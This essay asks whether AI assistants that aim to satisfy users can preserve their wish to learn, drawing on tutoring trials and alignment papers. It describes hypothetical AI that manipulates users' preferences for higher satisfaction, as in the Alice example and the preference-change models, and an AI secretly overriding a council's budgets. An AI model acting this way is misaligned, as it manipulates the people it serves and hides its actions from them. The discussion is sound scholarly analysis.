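If finished answers make later work feel harder, the student's choice on one night can affect her choice on another. In the simple model of present bias, she studies with an assistant's help when this takes 5 units of effort and the benefit counts for 6. If taking a finished answer on Tuesday made studying on Thursday feel like 7 units of effort, she would take the answer on Thursday too. But the researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone days.

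### Whether people like being guided

Students often speak well of guidance, but they can do so without measurably learning more. In the trial by Li, Liu and Ye, students rated the guided chatbot higher than standard ChatGPT for usefulness and learning value, and said they preferred it. UMass Amherst describes a smaller comparison on an economics course, in which one class of 29 students used AI with structured guidance and another of 28 did not. The first class reported more engagement and confidence, but the researchers found no measurable effect on exam scores. With so few students, they could have missed a modest benefit.

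Students' impressions of their learning can also be wrong when the chatbot gives answers. *The Answer Machine* reports that students with standard ChatGPT were more likely to feel that the material challenged them productively, but they later did worse in the exam. An assistant that judged by its users' satisfaction whether it was helping them grow would have had good reason to keep giving them answers.

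This is especially awkward for a preference-satisfying AI. The student wants to understand statistics, and she would presumably object if she knew that the answers were leaving her worse prepared. But she may be mistaken about how much she is learning, and the assistant couldn't then detect the problem from her mood or her reports. It would have to test her occasionally with a problem she solves without help.

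Dislike of guidance can be just as misleading. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 132 programming students used one of four chatbots. Two gave direct help, and two were Socratic, mostly responding with questions. Only one chatbot of each kind had the context of the student's problem. A student using the Socratic chatbot without this context complained of "circle reasoning" because it kept answering questions with more questions.

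This complaint seems fair. Students sent an average of 11.1 messages per problem with that chatbot, compared with averages of 4.1 to 5.1 with the other three. Much of the extra effort probably went into describing the problem, which taught them little about programming. Students who say they dislike being guided may be objecting to the effort of learning or to poor guidance, and a designer who assumes they just dislike the effort won't fix the guidance.

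### Whether people use it when they are free not to

Khanmigo is an AI tutor from Khan Academy, which provides online lessons and exercises. When pupils ask for help, it gives them hints and questions rather than answers. Oreopoulos and Low studied it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils who are behind in maths have remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes scheduled every day. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, where pupils could open Khanmigo with one click. The other year groups continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and software.

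The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the researchers estimate a gain of 0.14, the figure that Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, highlights in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But that estimate is for the whole programme, which added about half an hour of practice a week. The gain per hour was close to what other research has found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more. After the researchers allowed for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more than those who chatted less.

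Khanmigo may have added little because pupils seldom used it. In the second year, the researchers matched 563 pupils' messages to their exercise records. They found that 96 per cent of these pupils tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The researchers' classification shows that most messages were brief. The examples are their paraphrases of what pupils wrote or clicked.

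| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low-effort reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Most of the time pupils carried on without help, including after mistakes. Requests for answers were fairly uncommon, since they fall within the 12.6 per cent. Some of the pupils' short answers may reflect better engagement than they seem to, because a question such as what six times eight represents invites a short reply. Even so, a tutor that relies on children to ask good questions will often not get them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that many students struggled to work out what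 to ask.

At the end of January 2026, part-way through the trial's second year, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by itself shortly after the page loaded. The researchers detected no change in how often pupils sent it messages. A company that turned on a learning mode for everyone might find the same, since people can leave a window open and ignore it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to make it part of the exercises, but this came too late for the trial.

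Other programmes have had similar trouble. LA School Report describes a Stanford centre's study of an AI tutoring programme. Pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos and Low also cite an experiment in which human tutors encouraged children to use a literacy programme. The children used it more, but their reading did not improve, so getting people to use a tutoring programme is only part of the problem.

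Khanmigo's users could ignore the tutor, but doing so did not get them the answer. Students working at home can usually turn to another chatbot. In the programming experiment, 20 of the 132 students (15 per cent) said they had done so. The share was highest among those given the Socratic chatbot that knew their problem, at seven of 30 (23 per cent), and ranged from 9 to 15 per cent in the other groups. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance, though it is in the direction critics would predict, and some students may not have admitted to using another chatbot. But about three-quarters of the Socratic group reported staying with a chatbot that questioned them, which counts against the view of critics who think guidance always drives people away.

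Li, Liu and Ye's trial does not establish that students chose answers over guidance. *The Answer Machine* reports that students preferred the guided chatbot "and then they used" the standard one 12.9 per cent more often, and treats this as a failure to choose what they knew was better for them. But the trial was randomised, and the review describes its results as differences between groups with different tools. If each group had only one chatbot, the figure means that students with the standard version used it 12.9 per cent more than students with the guided version used theirs, and nobody need have chosen between the two.

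The best evidence that people will accept guidance freely comes from an econometrics course in Chile. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a chatbot from ten semesters of course materials and gave every student access. Before the midterm exam, he sent a randomly chosen third of the students three emails encouraging them to use it. The emails raised the share who reported using it by 11 percentage points, from 51 per cent, but hardly changed their marks.

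Before the final exam, Gallegos sent a newly randomised half of the class three different emails. They suggested using the chatbot as a tutor that reasons step by step, gave prompts for generating practice questions and getting feedback, and advised students to check its answers. Marks rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and the share who passed rose by 12.8 percentage points, from 65 per cent. Where Gallegos could separate marks by question type, the whole improvement came from questions that required students to write out their reasoning, with no detectable change on multiple-choice questions.

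The Chilean students were free to ignore this advice and use the course chatbot as they liked, and 95 per cent of those who had not been sent the advice were using general AI tools for their studies. Yet the share who said they used the chatbot largely as a tutor rose by 10 percentage points, from 62 per cent, and their average rating of its usefulness rose by 1.4 points, from 3.9 out of 10. It seems that many students were willing to work with a tutor and only needed to be shown how. An assistant could give the same advice without withholding anything, and so avoid the charge of paternalism.

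Gallegos relied on students' own reports of how they used the chatbot, and the emails may have improved their studying in other ways. The two sets of emails are also harder to compare than they seem, because students had much more at stake in the final exam. They had to pass the course to go on to a master's degree. The same advice might have done little in an ordinary week.

### Why students take shortcuts, and whose goal it was

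Some students' reasons for wanting shortcuts do not suggest that they wanted to learn but gave in to temptation. One pupil asked Khanmigo for the answer because the question had already been marked wrong and the pupil saw no point in doing it again. That reasoning makes sense only if the aim was a clean score. The mistake would have been a good reason to try again for a pupil who wanted to understand the question, so this pupil may not have wanted to learn from it. The programming student who complained about going round in circles was objecting to poor help, and may have wanted to learn all along.

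Defenders can generalise from the first case. Schools usually reward the finished product, so a student who hands in an AI's work may be responding sensibly to how her teachers mark it. If so, we can infer very little from her behaviour about whether she wants to learn. This reply also explains why AI tutors do well when an exam without AI is approaching, as in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues and before the final exam in Chile. Students who will soon have to work unaided want roughly the same things from a tutor as someone who sincerely wants to learn.

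Marks cannot be the whole explanation. Liu, Christian and colleagues gave no marks and paid a flat $3.40, which even someone who skipped every problem would have earned. Still, 61 per cent of the people with AI in the second experiment used it mainly to get answers. The flat fee rewarded finishing quickly, so this does not prove, as critics could claim, that people prefer ease even when nothing rewards the shortcut. These people had also signed up for a paid online study that turned out to involve fractions. There is no sign that they wanted to get better at fractions, so their choices can hardly show that such a wish gives way under temptation.

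The same doubt applies to nearly every trial of AI tutors. Their school district had put the Tennessee pupils in remedial maths, and econometrics was compulsory for the students in Chile. Some of these students surely wanted to learn, but researchers rarely asked, and a class average combines their results with those of students who only wanted to get through the course. Oreopoulos and Low note that the strongest results for learning software often come from the small minority who use it heavily. Perhaps these students really want to improve, in which case the defence works for them, or they may be diligent students who would have done well without the software.

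Letting people choose their own goals does not necessarily solve the problem. People who choose to join a gym still go less often than they planned, and a student can freely pick a course in September and resent it by November. An assistant should serve the wish a person still holds when the work becomes tedious, but the trials of tutors did not measure whether students had such a wish. The personality coach did start from goals its users had chosen, but it gave them no opportunity to take a shortcut.

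An experiment that combined the two would test the defence more directly. Researchers could recruit adults who want to learn statistics but will get no mark or certificate for it, and ask them beforehand how much tedium they would accept. They could then give some an ordinary assistant, some an assistant that offers a hint first but provides the answer on request, and the rest only a textbook. After several months, everyone would take a test without AI. If marking schemes explain most shortcuts, volunteers offered a hint should usually work from it without asking for the answer, even late at night. If present bias explains them, many would ask for the answer, say the next morning that they regretted it, and do worse in the test than those with only the textbook.

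## Whether the wish to improve would last in the care of a very capable AI

A student who wants to understand statistics, but would rather not work tonight, can resolve the conflict by becoming keener on the work or by ceasing to want to understand statistics. Either leaves her at peace with herself, as Frankfurt's willing addict is at peace with his craving. An assistant that judged its success by how satisfied she was would have no reason to favour the first outcome. The second may also take less effort, because teaching someone statistics takes months, while a few kind remarks on evenings when she is tired might persuade her that it doesn't matter.

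Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and helps her go on eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

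Alice is imaginary, but conversations with AI can change what real people think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which brief dialogues with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That change was probably for the better. A wish to learn may be harder to change than a belief, but an assistant would have years to change it.

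### Preferences that an AI can change

In the basic assistance game, the human's reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, drop that assumption. They describe the person by a cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects her judgement of what the AI does, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. When the AI takes an action a, the world moves from state s to s′ and the person moves from θ to θ′, with probability

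T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so an action can be bad by a person's current standards but good by the standards she will have once it has changed her. The AI needs a rule for deciding which standards count.

One example has only two cognitive states, tired and energised. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. After a nudge she is energised, and after being left alone she is tired. When tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. If she starts tired and the trainer does the same thing for ten days, the totals depend on which state's ratings it uses.

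| Whose ratings the trainer adds up | Leave her alone | Nudge her daily | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana's on each day | 100 | 800 | Nudging |
| Diana's at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Leaving her alone |
| Diana's at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Nudging |

In the top row, the trainer loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine. If it were planning for only two days, it would leave her alone, because that would score 20 and nudging would score 0. Over three days, nudging scores higher, by 100 to 30.

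Many people would be glad to have Diana's trainer, but Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers fit Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The same numbers also fit the statistics student. While she is keen, she rates being left to work at 10 and being told that statistics doesn't matter at −100. Once she no longer cares, she rates being told this at 100 and would miss it if it stopped. Any rule that uses only these numbers and requires the trainer to get Diana off the sofa also requires the assistant to talk the student out of her ambition.

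A more cautious rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. This protects the student but leaves Diana on the sofa, because each nudge takes away 110 points by the standards she has when tired. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each one either risks influence people would not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. One of the overly cautious rules requires people's preferences to develop just as they would have without the AI, which would forbid a tutor from inspiring a love of statistics.

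Second-order desires could help here. If Diana, while tired, wishes she felt like exercising, a nudge gives her a motive she wanted to have. The keen student does not want to stop being keen. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can rate what the AI does but cannot directly rate a change in preferences. If the model included such ratings, an AI could treat Diana and the student differently, as long as it relied on what each wanted before the change.

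Always following the earlier wish also causes problems. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant motivates him, and then he finds he hates being a poet. An AI that served only his original ambition would keep him writing for ever, and he would lose 10 points a day. People who pursue a wish to grow sometimes learn it was a mistake, and an assistant has to let them act on what they have learned.

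Designers also can't solve the problem by choosing how far ahead the AI plans. To help the student learn, it has to plan for whole terms rather than single evenings, but a long plan also gives it time to gain from changing her. Suppose an evening of study is worth 2 points to her, an evening of ease would be worth 3 if she had no ambitions, and the distress of losing her ambitions would take away 10 points, once. Over five evenings, letting her study scores 10 points and talking her out of her ambitions scores 5. Over 24 evenings, letting her study scores 48 and talking her out of them scores 62. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. An AI that maximises the ratings a person gives as she goes along will bring about the change if her average rating would be higher afterwards and the AI plans far enough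 ahead.

### Limiting influence without holding people to their old values

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should decide which kinds of shaping to permit. They propose an AI that tries to improve a person's well-being but must stay within five limits.

Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values. The formula adds up the conflict over time:

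J = Σ γᵗ · D(t)

D(t) is the amount of disagreement between the layers at time t, and γ can give later conflict less weight. Suppose each reluctant evening of study counts as 1 and γ is 1. A student who struggles through 24 such evenings scores 24, and one who abandons her ambition after two evenings scores 2. Kanwal and Tran want the opposite repair, where a person revises a practical goal so that it supports her deeper commitments again. But the formula measures only the amount of conflict, so giving up is the easier way to get a low score.

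Reflective endorsement doesn't correct this, because it depends on whether the person approves of what happened by the standards she has at the end, and a student who no longer cares about statistics will approve. Under epistemic integrity, the AI may not make her factual beliefs less accurate, so it could not falsely tell her that employers have stopped hiring statisticians, but in a world with very capable AI they might really have stopped.

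Bounded influence would protect her better. It compares her preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, and caps both the total difference and how fast it grows, so an assistant could not quickly talk her out of learning. But the cap would equally restrict an assistant that was helping her to love the subject. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education the baseline might be a human tutor, which would let an AI change students about as much as a good teacher does, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a good teacher.

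Of these limits, empowerment comes closest to protecting growth. When the AI is unsure what a person wants, it should preserve her ability to shape her own future, including her ability to revise what she values. This would stop an assistant from settling the student into a comfortable routine on little evidence. But the protection weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and an assistant that had watched someone choose ease for ten years might be very confident. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as one possible set and accept that designers also have to judge which changes in a person are improvements, which goes beyond satisfying her preferences.

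Holding people to what they used to want is also dangerous. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a person's values V respond to circumstances, which favour certain values E and keep changing. She learns from experience and moves towards E at a rate w. Her assistant works from a picture of her values, M, which it has built up from her past, and its influence pulls her back towards that picture at a rate α. The assistant updates the picture at a rate λ. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, she ends up trailing behind them by

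lag = v · (α + λ) / (λ · w)

With no pull from the assistant, the lag is v/w. It is twice as long when α and λ are both 0.1, the values Tomašev and colleagues use by default. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would be only a fifth longer than v/w. If institutions adapt to what people value, they slow down too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation".

This matters for the defence because stagnation includes no longer gaining better values. An assistant that held a student to the ambitions she had at eighteen might keep her studying statistics and stop her from discovering that she cares more about philosophy. But in the model, whatever circumstances favour is treated as the right direction for people to move in, and Tomašev and colleagues list its inability to recognise harmful change as a limitation. If the world moves towards a state where nobody needs to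 know anything, a person who still wants to learn counts as badly adapted. They propose that the assistant hold people less firmly when they have fallen behind circumstances, but it would then stop holding her to the wish to improve just when that wish was under most pressure.

A defender could ask the assistant to protect a user's general wish to keep learning but let her change subjects, since a student who drops statistics for philosophy is still growing. That instruction is sensible while the user endorses it. If she later gives up the general wish as well, an assistant that aims only to satisfy her preferences has to choose between her earlier preference for the instruction and her current preference to cancel it.

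### Whether people would learn if nobody needed them to

The wish to improve could also fade without any AI having an incentive to change it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell points out that children raised by wolves have some survival skills but do not write poetry or try to learn physics. He concludes that scientific curiosity isn't natural and that culture has built it up over thousands of years. By his estimate, people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because things would otherwise fall apart. He thinks we reward learning with grades, accolades and Nobel prizes mostly because it is useful. Once it stops being useful, he thinks these rewards might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it".

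Wiblin suggests to Russell that people would then do whatever they find most fulfilling. Russell replies that this depends on the culture they live in, because people are "extremely plastic". This weakens his answer to the charge of stagnation, that in the long run people do not want to be enfeebled. If people can learn from their culture to want almost anything, those living in a culture of ease might learn not to mind being enfeebled.

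The two claims are compatible if the wish belongs to people alive today and covers their descendants as well as themselves. Adults may keep it for life. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values, so a society's values change as one generation replaces another. Grandparents who grew up having to learn might go on learning from habit, while their grandchildren might never acquire the habit. An AI would then have to decide how much the grandparents' hopes for their grandchildren should count against what the grandchildren wanted.

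Russell's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. Children raised by wolves lack language and human company, so their lack of interest in physics is weak evidence about children who have books, teachers and friends but no need of a job. The experiments in which people persisted less after using AI lasted only minutes, so they do not settle whether the wish to improve would last. Russell also mentions that children raised by wolves don't speak Latin, which is a useful test case because hardly anyone has needed it for generations. Some people still learn it for pleasure, but far fewer than learned it when universities required it for admission. If other subjects went the same way, learning would survive as a minority interest.

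People also seek difficulty for its own sake. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid this because she wants the activity they make possible. Suits imagines a utopia in which machines do all the work and people have everything they need. He argues that they would spend their time playing games, some of which might look like our work, such as building a house by hand. But he ends with a vision of this utopia collapsing because most people need to believe they are useful and cannot bear to think they are only playing.

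C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher of games, describes in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) how people take on desires in order to have something to struggle for. Some players care about winning itself, but those Nguyen calls striving players adopt the desire to win for the sake of the struggle and drop it when the game is over. In the party game Twister, falling over is the best part, but it is funny only if the players were really trying to stay up. A striving player wants to have a certain desire for a while and manages to acquire it, even though nothing useful depends on it. Shortcuts don't tempt her much, because being told the answer to a crossword clue would spoil the struggle she wanted.

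This shows that people can still want difficulty when they no longer need it. But wanting difficulty does not guarantee growth, because a man can enjoy crosswords of the same difficulty for forty years. And the student who wants to know statistics but finds the work dull does not yet enjoy the difficulty.

Chess has long tested whether people keep playing a game when machines are better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human. In December 2022, the website Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy brought in many new players, but very large numbers of people have still taken up a game at which no human will ever be the best.

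The board game Go provides better evidence about improvement. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied how professionals' play changed after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. They used a later AI program to assess 5.8 million moves from the opening stages of professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they estimated how it affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose substantially.

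Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AI, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, but afterwards the gap was about 0.09.

The professionals seem to have done more than memorise the AI's moves. The roughly 60 per cent of their moves that differed from the program's choice also improved. Play got better between the 21st and 50th moves too, even though 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by the 21st move. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) adds that professionals now sustain positions whose parts depend more strongly on one another, much as the programs do.

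Other evidence suggests that players also stayed interested in the game. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Go players as enthusiastic about AlphaGo's new style and eager to learn from it, and reports that publicity around its matches drew new people to the game. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) describes how human experts in Korea still explain professional games to the public, now with AI evaluations to interpret. Shin and colleagues quote Lee as saying that AlphaGo made him realise he must study Go more, but three years later he retired, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, there was an opponent he could not defeat.

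Players may have become more skilled but less varied in how they play. In a survey of chess experts in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in playing style. But experts' impressions are poor evidence of what caused a change. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that the variety of Go openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AI surpassed human players. The disruption from AI was modest and brief compared with the changes over four centuries of recorded games.

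None of this fully answers Russell, because Go professionals still had a practical reason to improve. They compete for titles and prize money, and the rules forbid them to let a program choose their moves during a match, so the need for skill remains, whereas Russell expects it to disappear elsewhere. Long division is a less encouraging precedent. Calculators removed the need for it, nobody built a popular contest around it, and few adults practise it for fun.

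The student's wish to learn statistics might or might not last. She would be more likely to keep learning if she belonged to a group that met to argue about data without an AI, and whose members noticed when she was wrong. Societies could set up many such groups and contests, which may be the kind of steps Russell has in mind. A personal assistant could tell her about one, but it could not supply the other members, who would also have to want to learn.

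### Growing without making decisions that matter

Suppose such arrangements work and people go on learning, while AI makes every important decision because it decides better than people do. Nobody would have to seize power for this to happen. Wiblin suggests in the interview that as AI systems prove reliable, people will have less and less to add and will eventually stop supervising them. People might prefer to hand over the decision at each step, and they would end up safe and skilled but without power.

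A very capable AI can give people who want to improve themselves lessons and games while keeping the important decisions for itself. These people lose something they wanted only if their wish to improve includes a wish to make such decisions.

For many people, the wish to improve probably doesn't depend on having power over large decisions. A student who wants to understand statistics may have no desire to set interest rates. Amateur violinists improve for decades although little depends on how well they play. Throughout history, people with no say in how they were governed have mastered crafts and learned languages. Under almost any AI, people would also still make some important decisions themselves, such as whom to marry and whether to forgive a friend. Russell expects people to keep a useful role in caring for children, the old and one another, partly because they share the same kind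 of experience. He wants decades of research into how to do this well. Someone who became better at comforting the dying would have grown in a way that matters a great deal, without having power over anyone.

John Stuart Mill takes the opposite view in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagines a good and wise despot who manages a people's affairs for them, and asks what sort of human beings this would produce. He thinks only someone with an unusual taste for intellectual exercise would bother to think when thinking can have no effect, or train for a role they would never be allowed to fill.

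Chess players are evidence against Mill's claim about motivation, since millions of them think hard about positions that affect nothing outside the game. His case is stronger for abilities that people acquire only through responsibility. A person learns to make hard decisions partly by making them and living with the results. An exercise may teach her the method, but she knows that nobody will suffer if she gets it wrong.

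A town council might spend a year learning to draw up budgets, then discover that an AI has been secretly replacing each one with a better one. All the councillors have learned some accounting, so those who only wanted to understand public finance have lost little. But those who wanted to become people the town could rely on have good reason to feel cheated, because the town never relied on them. Their wish to improve included a wish to make real decisions, and an AI could satisfy it only by letting their budgets stand, even when they contained mistakes.

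Even people with no wish to improve themselves may have a reason to want someone to stay practised at making important decisions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that to control an AI, people must be able to override it and to recognise when they need to. Russell's design preserves the off switch, but if nobody has made an important decision for fifty years, there may be nobody left who can tell when to use it.

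Decisions that matter usually affect other people, so this part of the wish to grow is especially hard for a preference-satisfying AI to serve. Hospitals now let trainee surgeons operate under supervision because patients will need new surgeons when the current ones retire. If an AI operated better than any human, that reason would largely disappear, and most patients would prefer the AI. A trainee could still practise on a simulator as much as she liked, and might become extremely skilful, but an AI that weighed her wish to be responsible for a patient's life against the patient's wish to survive would almost never let her operate.
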